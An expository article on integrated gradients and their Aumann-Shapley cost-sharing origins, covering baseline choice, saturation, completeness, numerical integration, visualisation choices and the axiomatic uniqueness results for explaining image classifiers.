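# Aumann-Shapley values for explaining image classifiers, and how the choice of baseline changes the saliency map

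## What a saliency map claims, and why it needs a reference image

A saliency map shows how much each pixel in an image contributed to the score that an image classifier gave that image. Researchers use these maps to find out what a neural network relies on, for instance whether a network that grades eye disease responds to lesions in the retina or to an incidental feature of the photograph. Integrated gradients (IG), a standard way to compute them, comes from the economics of cost sharing, where the same formula is called the Aumann-Shapley value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

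Integrated gradients (IG) starts from a reference image, called the baseline, and tracks the classifier's score as the baseline gradually changes into the image being explained. It then divides the total change in score among the pixels, and each pixel's share is its attribution. The baseline is often a plain black image, but it can also be a blurred copy of the photograph or a sample of other photographs. Each choice can give a different map for the same prediction by the same network.

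### What the classifier takes in and puts out

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue). A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, turns that list into 1,000 scores, one for each class of object the photograph might show. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

The raw scores from the last layer, the logits, can take any value. A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. If the logits are z_1 to z_n, the probability of class c is

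y_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n)).

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.88 and 0.12.

The choice of which of these scores to explain can change the map. Adding 5 to both logits in the example leaves the probabilities at 0.88 and 0.12. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the added amount may depend on the image. Adding the same function of the pixels to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged on every image, but it can turn a map made from a single logit's slopes into almost anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a working network, with an addition that depends on one corner of a late layer. The addition strongly distorted maps of the logit made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method,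 but did not change maps of the probability.

There is still a case for using logits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred them when generating images that maximise a class score, because a probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) makes this more precise by writing the Grad-CAM map of a probability as a weighted sum of differences, each being the map for the chosen class's logit minus the map for another class's logit. A patch of fur that raises "cat" and "dog" equally cancels out of the difference between those two classes, so the probability map shows why the network ranked one class above the others, rather than everything that supports that class.

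For IG, Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* for using probabilities rather than logits, because training fits the probabilities to the labels and the logits are only an intermediate step. Their argument seems the better one when the question is about the classification itself, but practice varies. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defined IG for a function with values between 0 and 1, and a year later two of them reported IG results as differences between logits.

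### The gradient, and where it goes flat

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that number alone changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them, which is one reason the gradient was among the earliest saliency methods.

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the gradient saliency map with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. In such a classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image.

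The trouble lies in "close to". Sundararajan and colleagues give a very small example, a network with one input x and one ReLU, the standard switch in neural networks: ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The score, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. Beyond that point 1 − x is negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and the score stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0. As a measure of contribution, that would mean x had nothing to do with the score, although x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 took the score from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, does not help, since 2 × 0 is 0.

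Researchers call this saturation, and it also occurs outside toy networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, tracks the score of an ImageNet network, Inception V4, through a series of images that lead from the baseline to a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early in the series and barely changes near the photograph. The softmax contributes to this flattening. Lerma and Lucas work out that the slope of a class's probability against its own logit is y_c(1 − y_c), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and less than 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The gradient of the probability therefore carries less information as the network becomes more confident.

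Slopes at a single point are also sensitive to tiny changes in the image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small to see. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel's colours fluctuated sharply. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that such fluctuations cause the speckle in gradient maps, though they allowed that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network classifies.

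IG handles saturation by adding up the slopes along the whole path from the baseline to the image. In the toy network, this includes the slopes between 0 and 1, so x receives an attribution of 1.

### Compared with what?

A slope describes how the score would respond to a small change in a pixel, whereas an attribution is a pixel's share of the score the network has already given. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review of the field, that the score can be divided among the pixels in infinitely many ways, because there is only one prediction and as many unknowns as inputs. They add that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition. People usually think of it in terms of removal, so that a pixel's contribution is how much the score would drop without it.

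But removing an input means putting another value in its place. Take F again at x = 2. The input contributes 1 to the score compared with x = 0, a half compared with x = 0.5, and nothing compared with x = 1.5, where the score is already 1. None of the three figures is wrong, and nothing in the network singles one out. Sundararajan and colleagues connect this with how people assign blame, which is by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. Their definition of attribution therefore includes a baseline.

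The Aumann-Shapley value comes from game theory, where a game assigns a value to every coalition of players, so a player who stays out simply leaves a smaller coalition with its own value. A standard image classifier, however, needs a number in every position and cannot process an image with a hole in it. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025), a paper on faults in chip manufacture, illustrates the problem with a model that takes three measurements. To get the model's score for the first two alone, one must still put something in the third position. It could be the average of that measurement over the population, or one could run the model with many recorded values of it and average the scores. In computer vision, people may use zero.

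These substitutes encode different assumptions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with tabular data, warns that they are not interchangeable and that such data rarely offer a neutral reference point. The Distill article gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from medical records, including blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor way to represent "no information", even though it looks natural. If a patient did have that reading, IG with an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar an attribution of exactly 0, because the formula multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, which is zero here.

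Pixels have the same defect in a milder form, because zero is a colour that objects can have. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out pixels, the usual substitute for removing them, can itself bias the results. They also describe a partial solution using a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set, so it can do without some patches altogether. This gives "absent" a literal meaning for a whole patch, but not for a single pixel inside one. IG also needs intermediate stages between absence and presence, and a patch can only be in or out.

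Sundararajan and colleagues were fairly confident that most networks have a natural baseline where the prediction is neutral, such as the black image for object recognition. The Distill article treats a black baseline as one of several possible assumptions about missing information. It tries a number of alternatives but does not choose a best one.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Every baseline yields some map, so people need a standard for judging the maps. The literature has two that are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) defines faithfulness more plainly for saliency maps, where a map is faithful if it marks the pixels that the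 classifier uses.

The Distill article includes an example in which a plausible-looking map does not show what the network relies on. It uses a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a small patch in the top left corner whose brightness encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images scores above 99% accuracy. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, outlines the digit, where a person would expect the evidence to be. Expected gradients, a method that averages IG over many baselines, highlights the corner. Testing the network on images without the patch confirms that it relies on the patch.

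Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several kinds of saliency map, not including IG, on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. For malignant scans, most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion. But when they removed the highest-ranked patches and measured the network's confidence, the methods differed substantially. Two methods tied for the best result, although their maps of lesion-free scans looked noticeably different. The network was right on only 57% of test scans, but a map can still be faithful to a poor classifier, and such a map is arguably more useful than a reassuring one.

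Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of a map's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness. If people could tell by looking which pixels the model used, they would not need the map. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no method will be faithful in every case, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models or kinds of input. One assumption they find behind existing tests is that two models which always make the same predictions should receive the same explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret's altered networks show that maps of a single logit violate this assumption, unless the logits themselves count as the prediction.

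Someone who tries five baselines and keeps the one whose map best outlines the object has chosen a map because it looks plausible, and that map may be close to what an edge detector would produce.

### How attributions become a picture

IG gives each pixel three attributions, one per colour channel, and each may be positive or negative. Converting them into the single brightness or colour that a viewer sees requires several decisions, none of which involves the network.

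The first is how to merge the channels. Suppose a pixel has attributions of +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 in its three channels. They sum to 0, so a map of sums leaves the pixel dark. Simonyan and colleagues, who were drawing gradients, instead took the largest magnitude among the channels. That rule gives the same pixel 0.4, which may make it one of the brightest in the map.

A saliency map can also hide the sign of an attribution. The Distill article adds up the channels and draws the absolute value of the sum, so a pixel that lowered the score looks the same as one that raised it. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures of gradients on ImageNet, possibly because the sign there depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign. But the sign can also be informative. In a retinal photograph,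 Sundararajan and colleagues drew positive attributions in green and negative ones in red, and the lesions had negative interiors and positive rims. They took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. With absolute values, the rim and the interior could have merged into one bright spot.

A few pixels usually have values far above the rest. Smilkov and colleagues warn that if the brightest shade represents the highest value, the map may look almost entirely black. The common remedy is to cap values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 10,000 pixels, the top 100 then all appear at full brightness, even if their original values differ by a factor of fifty.

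Some saliency maps also include the photograph. For their object-recognition examples, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled each pixel of the image by its attribution, so viewers can immediately see which parts of the photograph the attributions correspond to. However, the photograph's own edges also appear in the map, and a black pixel stays black whatever its attribution.

Rescaling also hides the sum of the attributions, which for IG equals the image's score minus the baseline's score. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) observed this in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. As they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, the sum fell towards 0, but every map still ranged from black to white because it had been rescaled. They printed the sum under each map.

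## The Aumann-Shapley formula, from shared costs to pixels

Economists worked out the formula behind IG to divide shared costs, decades before anyone applied it to a neural network.

### Sharing a bill among a few players

Suppose Ann and Ben both want an internet connection. Ann's line alone would cost 6 and Ben's faster line would cost 10, but a single line for both costs 12. If Ann signs up first, she accounts for 6 and Ben adds another 6. If Ben signs up first, he accounts for 10 and Ann adds only 2. Neither order is fairer, so a natural solution is to average each person's amount over the two orders. Ann then pays 4 and Ben pays 8, which adds up to the full 12.

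These are their Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published the idea in 1953. A game in his sense has n players and a function v that gives a value v(S) to every coalition S, meaning any group of players. The empty coalition has a value of 0. A player's Shapley value is the amount that the player adds on joining, averaged over all n! orders in which the players could join. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also give it as a sum over coalitions:

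s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include player i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i. As players join in any order, the total value goes from 0 to the value of the full group, so the Shapley values add up to the full group's value.

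In another small game, three players earn 1 if all of them take part and nothing otherwise. Whoever joins last adds 1 and the others add 0. Each player comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

### A continuum of players

Many economic situations involve so many players that no single one matters much. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom is individually significant. They published the full theory as a book in 1974. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) gives the example of a company with an "ocean" of minor shareholders, who can influence a vote only as part of a coalition.

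With so many players, the average over orders becomes simpler. Imagine a huge crowd, 40% type A and 60% type B, lined up at random. Any given person is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, so the group ahead of her may be small or large. Unless that group is very small, its mix of types will be close to 40:60, as in any large random sample. Game theorists call a group with exactly the crowd's mix a perfect sample. A player's value is then what she adds to a perfect sample containing a fraction t of everyone, averaged over all t from 0 to 1.

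This is known as the diagonal formula. As *Values and Derivatives* points out, a marginal contribution is easiest to express as a derivative. Suppose that the value of a coalition is f(x_A, x_B), where x_A is the fraction of all type A players who belong to it and x_B is the same fraction for type B. In a perfect sample of size t, both fractions equal t. The type A players together receive

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_A (t, t) dt,

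and the type B players receive the same integral with x_B in place of x_A. The points (t, t) lie on the diagonal of a square, which gives the formula its name.

The formula is also a good approximation for large finite games. Neyman states that, for a fixed smooth function f, every player's ordinary Shapley value approaches the diagonal integral as the largest player's share of the whole shrinks towards zero. The error becomes negligible even compared with the player's size.

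### From telephone bills to prices

The first use of this theory for sharing costs was in telephone billing. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) considered an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and has to charge many small users fair rates that cover all the costs. They treated the problem as a game with a continuum of players and used the game's value to set the rates. Cornell University adopted this method for its internal billing.

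Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, write the method as a formula for prices. A firm makes several goods in quantities a = (a_1, …, a_m), and F gives the cost of making any combination of them. The Aumann-Shapley price for one unit of good i is

p_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (ta) dt,

so good i is responsible for a_i × p_i of the total cost. Samet and Tauman explain this by imagining that production grows in proportion from zero to a. At t = 0.3, for example, the firm has made 30% of the final quantity of every good. At each stage there is a marginal cost for good i, the cost of making slightly more of it, and the price is the average of these marginal costs over all stages. With only one good, this is simply the average cost per unit. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, accordingly describes Aumann-Shapley prices as a natural extension of average-cost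 pricing to several goods.

A more familiar rule in economics is to charge the marginal cost at the final level of production. Samet and Tauman show that both rules belong to one family of rules, which differ only in the weight they give each stage of production. Marginal-cost pricing puts all the weight on the last stage, while Aumann-Shapley pricing weights every stage equally. Equal weighting guarantees that the prices recover the whole cost.

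Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, illustrate the difference with a firm that makes two goods using the cheaper of two technologies. One technology costs 3x_1 + 2x_2 and the other costs x_1 + x_2 + 9. The firm makes six units of each good, which costs 21 with the second technology, the cheaper one at that scale. But as production grows from zero, the first technology is cheaper until the firm has made three units of each. The marginal cost of good 1 is therefore 3 for the first half of the growth and 1 for the second half, and its price is the average, 2. For good 2 the marginal costs are 2 and 1, so the price is 1.5. Selling six units of each at these prices brings in 12 + 9 = 21, which covers the cost. Prices set at the final marginal costs, 1 for each good, would bring in only 12.

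The gradient of a saturated classifier has the same weakness as those final marginal costs.

### The formula for a classifier

The version for neural networks by Sundararajan and colleagues replaces the terms of cost sharing as follows.

| Cost sharing | Image classifier |
|---|---|
| Good i | Number i in the image (one colour channel of one pixel) |
| Quantity produced, a_i | Change from baseline to image, x_i − x′_i |
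| Cost, F | Class score, F |
| Producing nothing | The baseline, x′ |
| Production at stage t | The image a fraction α of the way from the baseline |
| Marginal cost | Gradient |
| Total charge to good i | Attribution |

The formula for IG is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the photograph x. With a black baseline, the images in between are darker versions of the photograph. At each image, ∂F/∂x_i is the slope of the class score with respect to number i, and the integral averages these slopes along the line. Multiplying the average slope by x_i − x′_i, the change in number i, gives that number's contribution in units of the score.

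Because of this multiplication, the attributions do not depend on the units of the pixel values. Switching from a scale of 0 to 255 to a scale of 0 to 1 makes the slopes 255 times larger and the differences 255 times smaller, so the attributions stay the same. Samet and Tauman require the same of prices, so measuring a good in tonnes instead of kilograms should not change what anyone pays. Slopes alone do depend on the units, which can affect a gradient map when a network's preprocessing scales red, green and blue differently.

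IG also inherits a limitation from the diagonal formula. Neyman notes that two games have the same values if they agree on all coalitions close to a perfect sample, even if they differ on every other coalition. Similarly, IG depends only on how the network behaves close to the line between the baseline and the image. Two networks with the same outputs near that line have identical maps for that image, even if their outputs differ widely on other photographs.

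Applying a cost-sharing formula to scores needs some justification, because a cost normally never falls when production rises, whereas making a pixel brighter can lower a score. A pixel may also be darker in the image than in the baseline, which would correspond to a negative quantity. Sundararajan and Najmi show how to solve both problems, provided that the slopes of the score are bounded. They first shift each pixel value so that its baseline is zero, and reverse its sign if the image lies below the baseline. They then add a linear function to the score, steep enough that the sum never falls when any value rises. The original score is this sum minus the linear function, and both of those behave like costs. Since IG of a difference is the difference of the two IGs, each attribution is one cost share minus another, so it can be negative even though a cost share cannot.

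The formula requires slopes, but a function built from ReLUs has corners, where the slope changes abruptly, like the cost of the firm that switched technologies. If the line crosses a corner at a single point, the average is unaffected. But a line can also run along a corner for its whole length, and then no slope exists at any point on it. This happens with the smaller of two inputs, min(x_1, x_2), on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

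Haimanko dealt with this in economics with a version of the formula that, in effect, nudges the line in random directions and averages the results. For min(x_1, x_2), it gives each input one half. For neural networks, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that IG for models with ReLU and max functions coincides with IG for approximations that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

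### Why the attributions add up

Completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline, follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) be the score of the image a fraction α of the way along the line:

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Then g(0) is the baseline's score and g(1) is the image's score. As α increases, all the numbers in the image change together, and number i changes at the rate x_i − x′_i. The chain rule says that the rate of change of the score is the sum of the effects of all these changes:

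g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i.

Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0). On the right side, x_i − x′_i does not depend on α, so it can move outside the integral, and each term becomes IG_i(x). The result is

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

All attributions are therefore in the same unit, and one can add them up over any part of the input, such as a lesion or the background of a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

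Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided. The same proof works for any smooth path from the baseline to the image, and different paths can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues gave separate arguments for the straight line. One was a uniqueness claim, but other researchers later found counterexamples to it.

### A worked example

Take a "network" with two inputs and the score F = x_1·x_2². The baseline is (0, 0), where the score is 0, and the input is (1, 1), where the score is 1. The two slopes are

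∂F/∂x_1 = x_2² and ∂F/∂x_2 = 2·x_1·x_2.

On the straight line both inputs equal α, so the slopes are α² and 2α². The average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Both inputs change by 1, so the attributions equal the average slopes, 1/3 for x_1 and 2/3 for x_2. They add up to 1, as completeness requires. The slopes at the input itself are 1 and 2, which add up to three times the score.

The three-player game from earlier shows why x_2 gets twice as much as x_1. The score is a product of three factors, x_1, x_2 and x_2 again, and all three are necessary for a score above zero. If they were separate inputs, each would get 1/3. Since x_2 supplies two of them, it gets 2/3. Samet and Tauman explicitly require prices to add up in this way, so that a bundle of two goods costs as much as the two goods separately.

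An ordinary Shapley calculation with x_1 and x_2 as the only two players instead gives each input 1/2, because whichever input switches from 0 to 1 last adds the entire score. Sundararajan and Najmi get from this calculation to IG by cutting the change in each input into m equal pieces and treating every piece as a player. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) uses the same idea for goods that come in whole units, with each unit as a separate player.

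For F = x_1·x_2², if each input is split into m pieces, the pieces of x_1 together receive 1/3 + 1/(6m). That is 0.5 with one piece per input, 0.417 with two, 0.35 with ten and 0.335 with a hundred. As the pieces get smaller, a random order of switching them on stays closer to the diagonal, and x_1's share approaches the 1/3 that IG gives it.

### Computing the integral

For a real network there is no simple expression for the slopes along the line, so a program samples them at m points and takes the average. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and use the slope at the end of each step:

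IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1, …, m.

With four steps in the worked example, α takes the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The values of α² are then 0.0625, 0.25, 0.5625 and 1, which average 0.469 instead of 1/3. The two attributions add up to 1.406, which is 41% too high. This happens because the slopes increase along the line, so each step is sampled at its steepest point. Sampling at the middle of each step, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, is much more accurate with the same number of steps.

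| Method (four steps) | x_1 | x_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of each step | 0.469 | 0.938 | 1.406 |
| Middle of each step | 0.328 | 0.656 | 0.984 |
| Exact value | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 |

Sampling at the end of each step takes 31 steps to get the total within 5% of the true value, while sampling in the middle takes only 3. In this example both methods give x_2 exactly twice as much as x_1, so the error shows up in the total but not in a saliency map that rescales its values.

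Completeness provides a simple check: the attributions should sum to the difference between the network's scores for the image and the baseline, which can be computed without integration. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps if the sum and the difference do not roughly agree. In 2017 they found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

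The check is good at catching a sudden rise in the score between two sample points. Suppose the score climbs from 0 to 1 between α = 0.01 and α = 0.03 and is flat everywhere else. With 20 steps, the first sample is at 0.05, so every sampled slope is zero and the attributions add up to 0 instead of 1. A failed check means that more steps are needed, but passing does not guarantee that there are enough, because errors in individual attributions can cancel out. For F = x_1² − x_2² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the correct attributions are 1 and −1. A single step that samples the slopes at the input gives 2 and −2, which add up to the correct total of 0 even though both are twice their true size.

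Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so IG with 300 steps takes about 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. The steps are independent, so a computer can process many at once. The number of steps need not grow with the size of the image, because each backward pass gives the slopes for all pixels. Switching pixels on one at a time takes far more computation. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, an image of 100 by 100 pixels would require 10,000 runs of the network for a single order, and the ordinary Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

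### Nothing costs nothing, but no image is sure to score zero

The economic theory assumes that a firm that produces nothing has no costs, or F(0) = 0. Mirman and colleagues show that without this assumption, two requirements of Aumann-Shapley pricing contradict each other. Suppose a firm makes one unit each of two goods, and its cost is x_1 + x_2 + C, where C is a fixed cost that it pays regardless of how much it makes. The first requirement is that goods that affect the cost in the same way have the same price, so these two prices should be equal. The second is that one can split a cost into parts, price each part separately and add up the results. If the parts are x_1 and x_2 + C, good 1 has a price of 1 and good 2 has a price of 1 + C. Mirman and colleagues resolve this by relaxing the rule about splitting costs, and spread the fixed cost over the goods in proportion to their Aumann-Shapley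 prices.

The baseline's score is the classifier's equivalent of a fixed cost. A softmax probability is never exactly zero, even for a blank image. The probabilities always add up to 1, so with 1,000 classes at least one must have a probability of 0.001 or more, and it can be much higher.

IG avoids the contradiction by leaving the baseline's score undivided. Sundararajan and Najmi note that economists assume F(0) = 0 only to simplify the requirement that the shares add up to the full cost. The assumption is unnecessary if the shares have to add up to F(x) − F(x′) instead, but the attributions then explain the difference between the two scores rather than the whole score. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and gives the baseline 0.2. The attributions add up to 0.7, and the remaining 0.2 is not attributed to any pixel. Spreading it in proportion, as Mirman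 and colleagues do with fixed costs, would multiply every attribution by about 1.29. The map would look the same after rescaling, but it would credit the photograph's pixels with the 0.2 that the network gives without them. If the photograph scored only 0.1, the attributions would add up to −0.1, and the map would explain why the photograph scores lower than the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise checking that the baseline's score is close to zero, as they report it is for a black image. One can then read the attributions as shares of the image's own score. They add that a low score is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope, for example, can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". With that image as the baseline, the map for an elephant could include traces of the microscope.

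## What the axioms settle, and the rival ways of moving from baseline to image

Many methods satisfy completeness, so researchers list further properties that a sensible method should have, called axioms, and work out which methods satisfy them all. The 2017 uniqueness claim for IG relied on this kind of argument, and the work that corrected it also shows how much the axioms leave undecided.

### Seven axioms

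In the table, A_i(x, x′, F) is the attribution a method gives to number i of the image x, for baseline x′ and score F.

| Axiom | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | If F(z) = G(z) for every image z, then A_i(x, x′, F) = A_i(x, x′, G) |
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ only in number i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then A_i(x, x′, F) ≠ 0 |
| Dummy | If F never depends on number i, then A_i(x, x′, F) = 0 |
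| Linearity | A_i(x, x′, aF + bG) = a·A_i(x, x′, F) + b·A_i(x, x′, G) |
| Symmetry | If swapping numbers i and j never changes F, and x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j, then A_i(x, x′, F) = A_j(x, x′, F) |
| Affine scale invariance | A_i(x, x′, F) = A_i(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹), where T changes one number x_j to c·x_j + d, with c ≠ 0 |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If F never falls as numbers move from their baseline values towards their image values, then A_i(x, x′, F) ≥ 0 |

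Implementation invariance means that attributions depend only on a network's scores, not on how it computes them. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Deep SHAP, a method that applies the Shapley value one layer at a time, breaks this rule. Suppose the score is x_1·x_2·x_3, all inputs are 1 and the baseline is all zeros. If the network multiplies x_1 by x_2 first, Deep SHAP gives attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x_2 by x_3 first, the attributions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although the two networks agree on every input.

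Sensitivity rules out the plain gradient, which gives 0 to the only input of the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Dummy rules out the opposite mistake, giving credit to an input that the network ignores. This can happen when a Shapley calculation replaces missing inputs with an average over matching cases in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the score is x_2². Almost all cases in the data are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a very rare case is (5, 5). The average score is about 2.5, while the rare case scores 25. Knowing that either input is 5 is enough to identify the rare case, so each input gets half of the difference, about 11.25, even though the score doesn't depend on x_1.

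Linearity requires that if an ensemble averages the scores of two networks, its map is the average of their two maps. This is hard to satisfy for methods that adjust their procedure to the network. Symmetry rules out switching inputs on in one fixed order. For x_1·x_2·x_3, such a method would give the entire score to whichever input comes last, although swapping any two inputs leaves the product unchanged.

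Affine scale invariance means that the attributions do not depend on an input's unit or zero point, so a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In the table, F∘T⁻¹ is the same network with an extra first step that converts the input back to the old scale. For images, the axiom implies that subtracting the average colour from every pixel does not change the map, as long as one also subtracts it from the baseline. A baseline of all zeros represents black before the subtraction but the average colour afterwards.

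Non-decreasing positivity is a later addition, which repairs a flaw in the original argument for IG.

### The uniqueness claim of 2017 and its repair

The argument concerns path methods. A path method moves from the baseline to the image along some route γ(α), and credits each number with the changes in score that its own movement causes along the way:

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (γ(α)) × γ_i′(α) dα.

Here γ_i′(α) is the rate at which number i changes. On a straight line this rate is always x_i − x′_i, which gives the formula for IG. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. If both claims were true, IG would be the only single-path method that satisfies all of these axioms.

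For the first claim, they cited Eric Friedman's 2004 cost-sharing theorem. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem does not apply to neural networks. It covers only smooth cost functions that start at zero and never decrease, and only methods whose cost shares are never negative. A classifier's score can decrease, so its attributions sometimes have to be negative.

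If a method may give negative attributions, its path can take detours. Lundstrom and colleagues use the score x_1·x_2, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 0) as the input. Their path first raises x_2 to 1, which leaves the score at 0. It then raises x_1 to 1, which raises the score to 1, and finally lowers x_2 back to 0, which returns the score to 0. So x_1 receives 1 and x_2 receives −1, even though x_2 has the same value in the baseline and the input. This method satisfies all four axioms in the claim but differs from IG, which gives x_2 an attribution of 0.

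Non-decreasing positivity excludes the detour, because raising either input never lowers x_1·x_2, so neither attribution should be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues add this axiom and prove a corrected theorem, which states that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average over monotone paths, on which each input moves only towards its value in the image. The weights in the average may depend on the image and the baseline, but not on the network. The theorem holds for smooth networks, and for networks with ReLUs as long as the paths do not run along the corners.

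Sundararajan and Najmi's reduction of attribution to cost sharing needs the same correction. They claimed that any method satisfying linearity and affine scale invariance gives the difference between two sets of cost shares. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample for functions of one input, a method that returns F(x′) − F(x), the negative of the correct value. It satisfies both axioms but would assign a negative cost share when the cost rises.

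The second claim in the 2017 argument fails because the symmetry axiom compares only inputs that have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. It puts no restriction on how other inputs move relative to each other, as Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example in which number i follows

γ_i(α) = x′_i + (x_i − x′_i) × α^((x_i − x′_i)²).

Along this path, numbers that change by the same amount move together, as symmetry requires, but numbers that change by different amounts do not. For the score x_1·x_2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), IG gives x_1 and x_2 0.25 each, while this path gives x_1 0.4 and x_2 0.1.

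### Four ways to single out IG

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then prove four uniqueness theorems that do hold. Each combines some familiar assumptions with a more distinctive one.

| What singles out IG | What the theorem also assumes |
|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | The method uses a single monotone path |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity |
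| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness and dummy; for networks with ReLUs, also non-decreasing positivity |
| A rule for products of powers | Attributions for better and better Taylor approximations approach those for the function itself |

In the first theorem, affine scale invariance closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found because it requires the path to keep the same shape in any units. The curved path above does not meet this requirement, since how much it bends depends on the units.

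Proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to its input when the baseline is zero and the score depends only on the sum of the inputs. For the score (x_1 + x_2)³ and the input (5, 1), the total is 216, and IG gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the inputs were amounts two people had invested in the same project, proportional shares would seem fair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks less natural in machine learning.

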